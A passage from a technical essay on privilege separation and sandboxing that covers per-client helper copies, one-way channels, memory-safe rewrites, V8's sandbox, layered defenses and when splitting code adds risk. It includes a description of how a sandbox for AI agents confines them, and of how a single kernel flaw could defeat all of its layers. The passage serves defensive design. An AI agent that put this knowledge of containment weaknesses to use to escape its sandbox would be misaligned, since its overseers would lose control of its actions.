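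One repair is to give each client its own copy of the helper. *Airlock* (2026) describes how OpenShell, Nvidia's system for running AI agents, starts a separate supervisor for each agent. The supervisor checks the agent's network traffic against its policy and adds credentials, so capturing one supervisor shouldn't expose the credentials of the others. Sultana's *Towards Practical Application-level Support for Privilege Separation* reports that across 19 ways of splitting existing programs, execution time rose by less than 2 percent and memory use grew in proportion to the number of compartments. Four known vulnerabilities became unexploitable. These results are for divided programs rather than copies for different clients, but memory is likely to be the main overhead of copies too. The benefit disappears if all the copies use one mirror or one password.

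One repair is to let data flow in only one direction. A helper that only receives data, like su's audit library, can still read whatever arrives. If the helper only sends data, it can't receive secrets through that channel, but it can still send malformed data. The sender can't learn whether its message arrived, so this repair suits logs and reports better than messages that need an answer.

**Memory-safe languages.** A language such as Rust prevents many of the memory errors that attackers use to capture helpers, but it would help less in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every Chrome attack that defenders caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and 60 percent of these flaws were in V8. Roughly half of the V8 bugs found and exploited affected its compilers, which turn JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. A compiler written in a safe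 language can still generate unsafe code if its logic is wrong. V8's developers say that removing those compilers and rewriting the rest in a safe language could work, but would make the engine 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse for heavy computation.

An ordinary file parser doesn't generate machine code, so a rewrite should help it more. It would do nothing about prompt injection.

Formal verification like seL4's is realistic for a small monitor or kernel, but not for a browser's privileged process. Developers who want to verify the privileged side later should keep it small now.

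V8's sandbox adds about 1 percent overhead or less on typical workloads. It also changes the kind of bug an attacker needs. V8's own flaws tend to be subtle logic errors, whereas nearly all the ways past the sandbox so far have been simple memory errors, which existing tools can catch. The developers caution that they have seen few of these sandbox bugs. When they opened the sandbox to their reward program, they also warned that it wasn't yet a strong boundary.

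A second defense adds much more protection if it fails for different reasons than the first. OpenShell uses one Linux feature to intercept an agent's network calls and another to limit its file access, and it puts a network barrier around the sandbox that allows only the channel to the supervisor. The barrier still helps if someone writes a bad rule for intercepting calls. But the two Linux features depend on the same kernel, and if the barrier does too, one kernel flaw might defeat all three. A virtual machine or a separate network device would be a more independent second defense.

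In most cases, removing unneeded rights should come first, because it works whatever flaw the attacker uses and usually takes little work. The next repair depends on what the test found. If a shared service connected the clients, separate copies of the helper won't isolate them until that service is removed. If the stand-in got across the boundary through a complicated message, simplifying that message is better than adding another layer of isolation behind it.

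### When a further split adds more risk than it removes

Every split adds message-passing code, which can have flaws. In the estimate, a second split that halves *b* from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the total risk by about 0.30 × 0.05, or 0.015. But if outsiders can reach the new interface and this raises *d* from 0.02 to 0.04, the total risk rises from 0.049 to 0.054. The split is worthwhile only if it raises *d* by less than about 0.015. If only a captured helper can reach the new interface, the interface's flaws count toward *b* instead, and the split may not halve *b*.

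Kettle warns that modules can be too small. Separating two pieces of code that constantly need each other's data requires a wide interface, which adds complexity and gives an attacker more to exploit. Kettle's security key therefore has only two sandboxed modules, one for the USB connection and one for interpreting requests, while the secret key stays with the trusted code. The USB module still has to configure power and clock settings that it shares with the chip's other devices, so an attacker who captures it could interfere with those devices.

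Singh and Srinivasa measured a case in which an added component, a mediator, created a new route out for data. Removing the mediator wasn't a satisfactory fix because the uploads were necessary, but a mediator that checked only destinations was worse for secrecy than none. Before adding such a component, a designer should list each request it will accept and compare the list with the rights the split takes away. If the component has to accept arbitrary text, file names or complicated objects to do its job, leaving the code together and removing some of its rights may well be safer.
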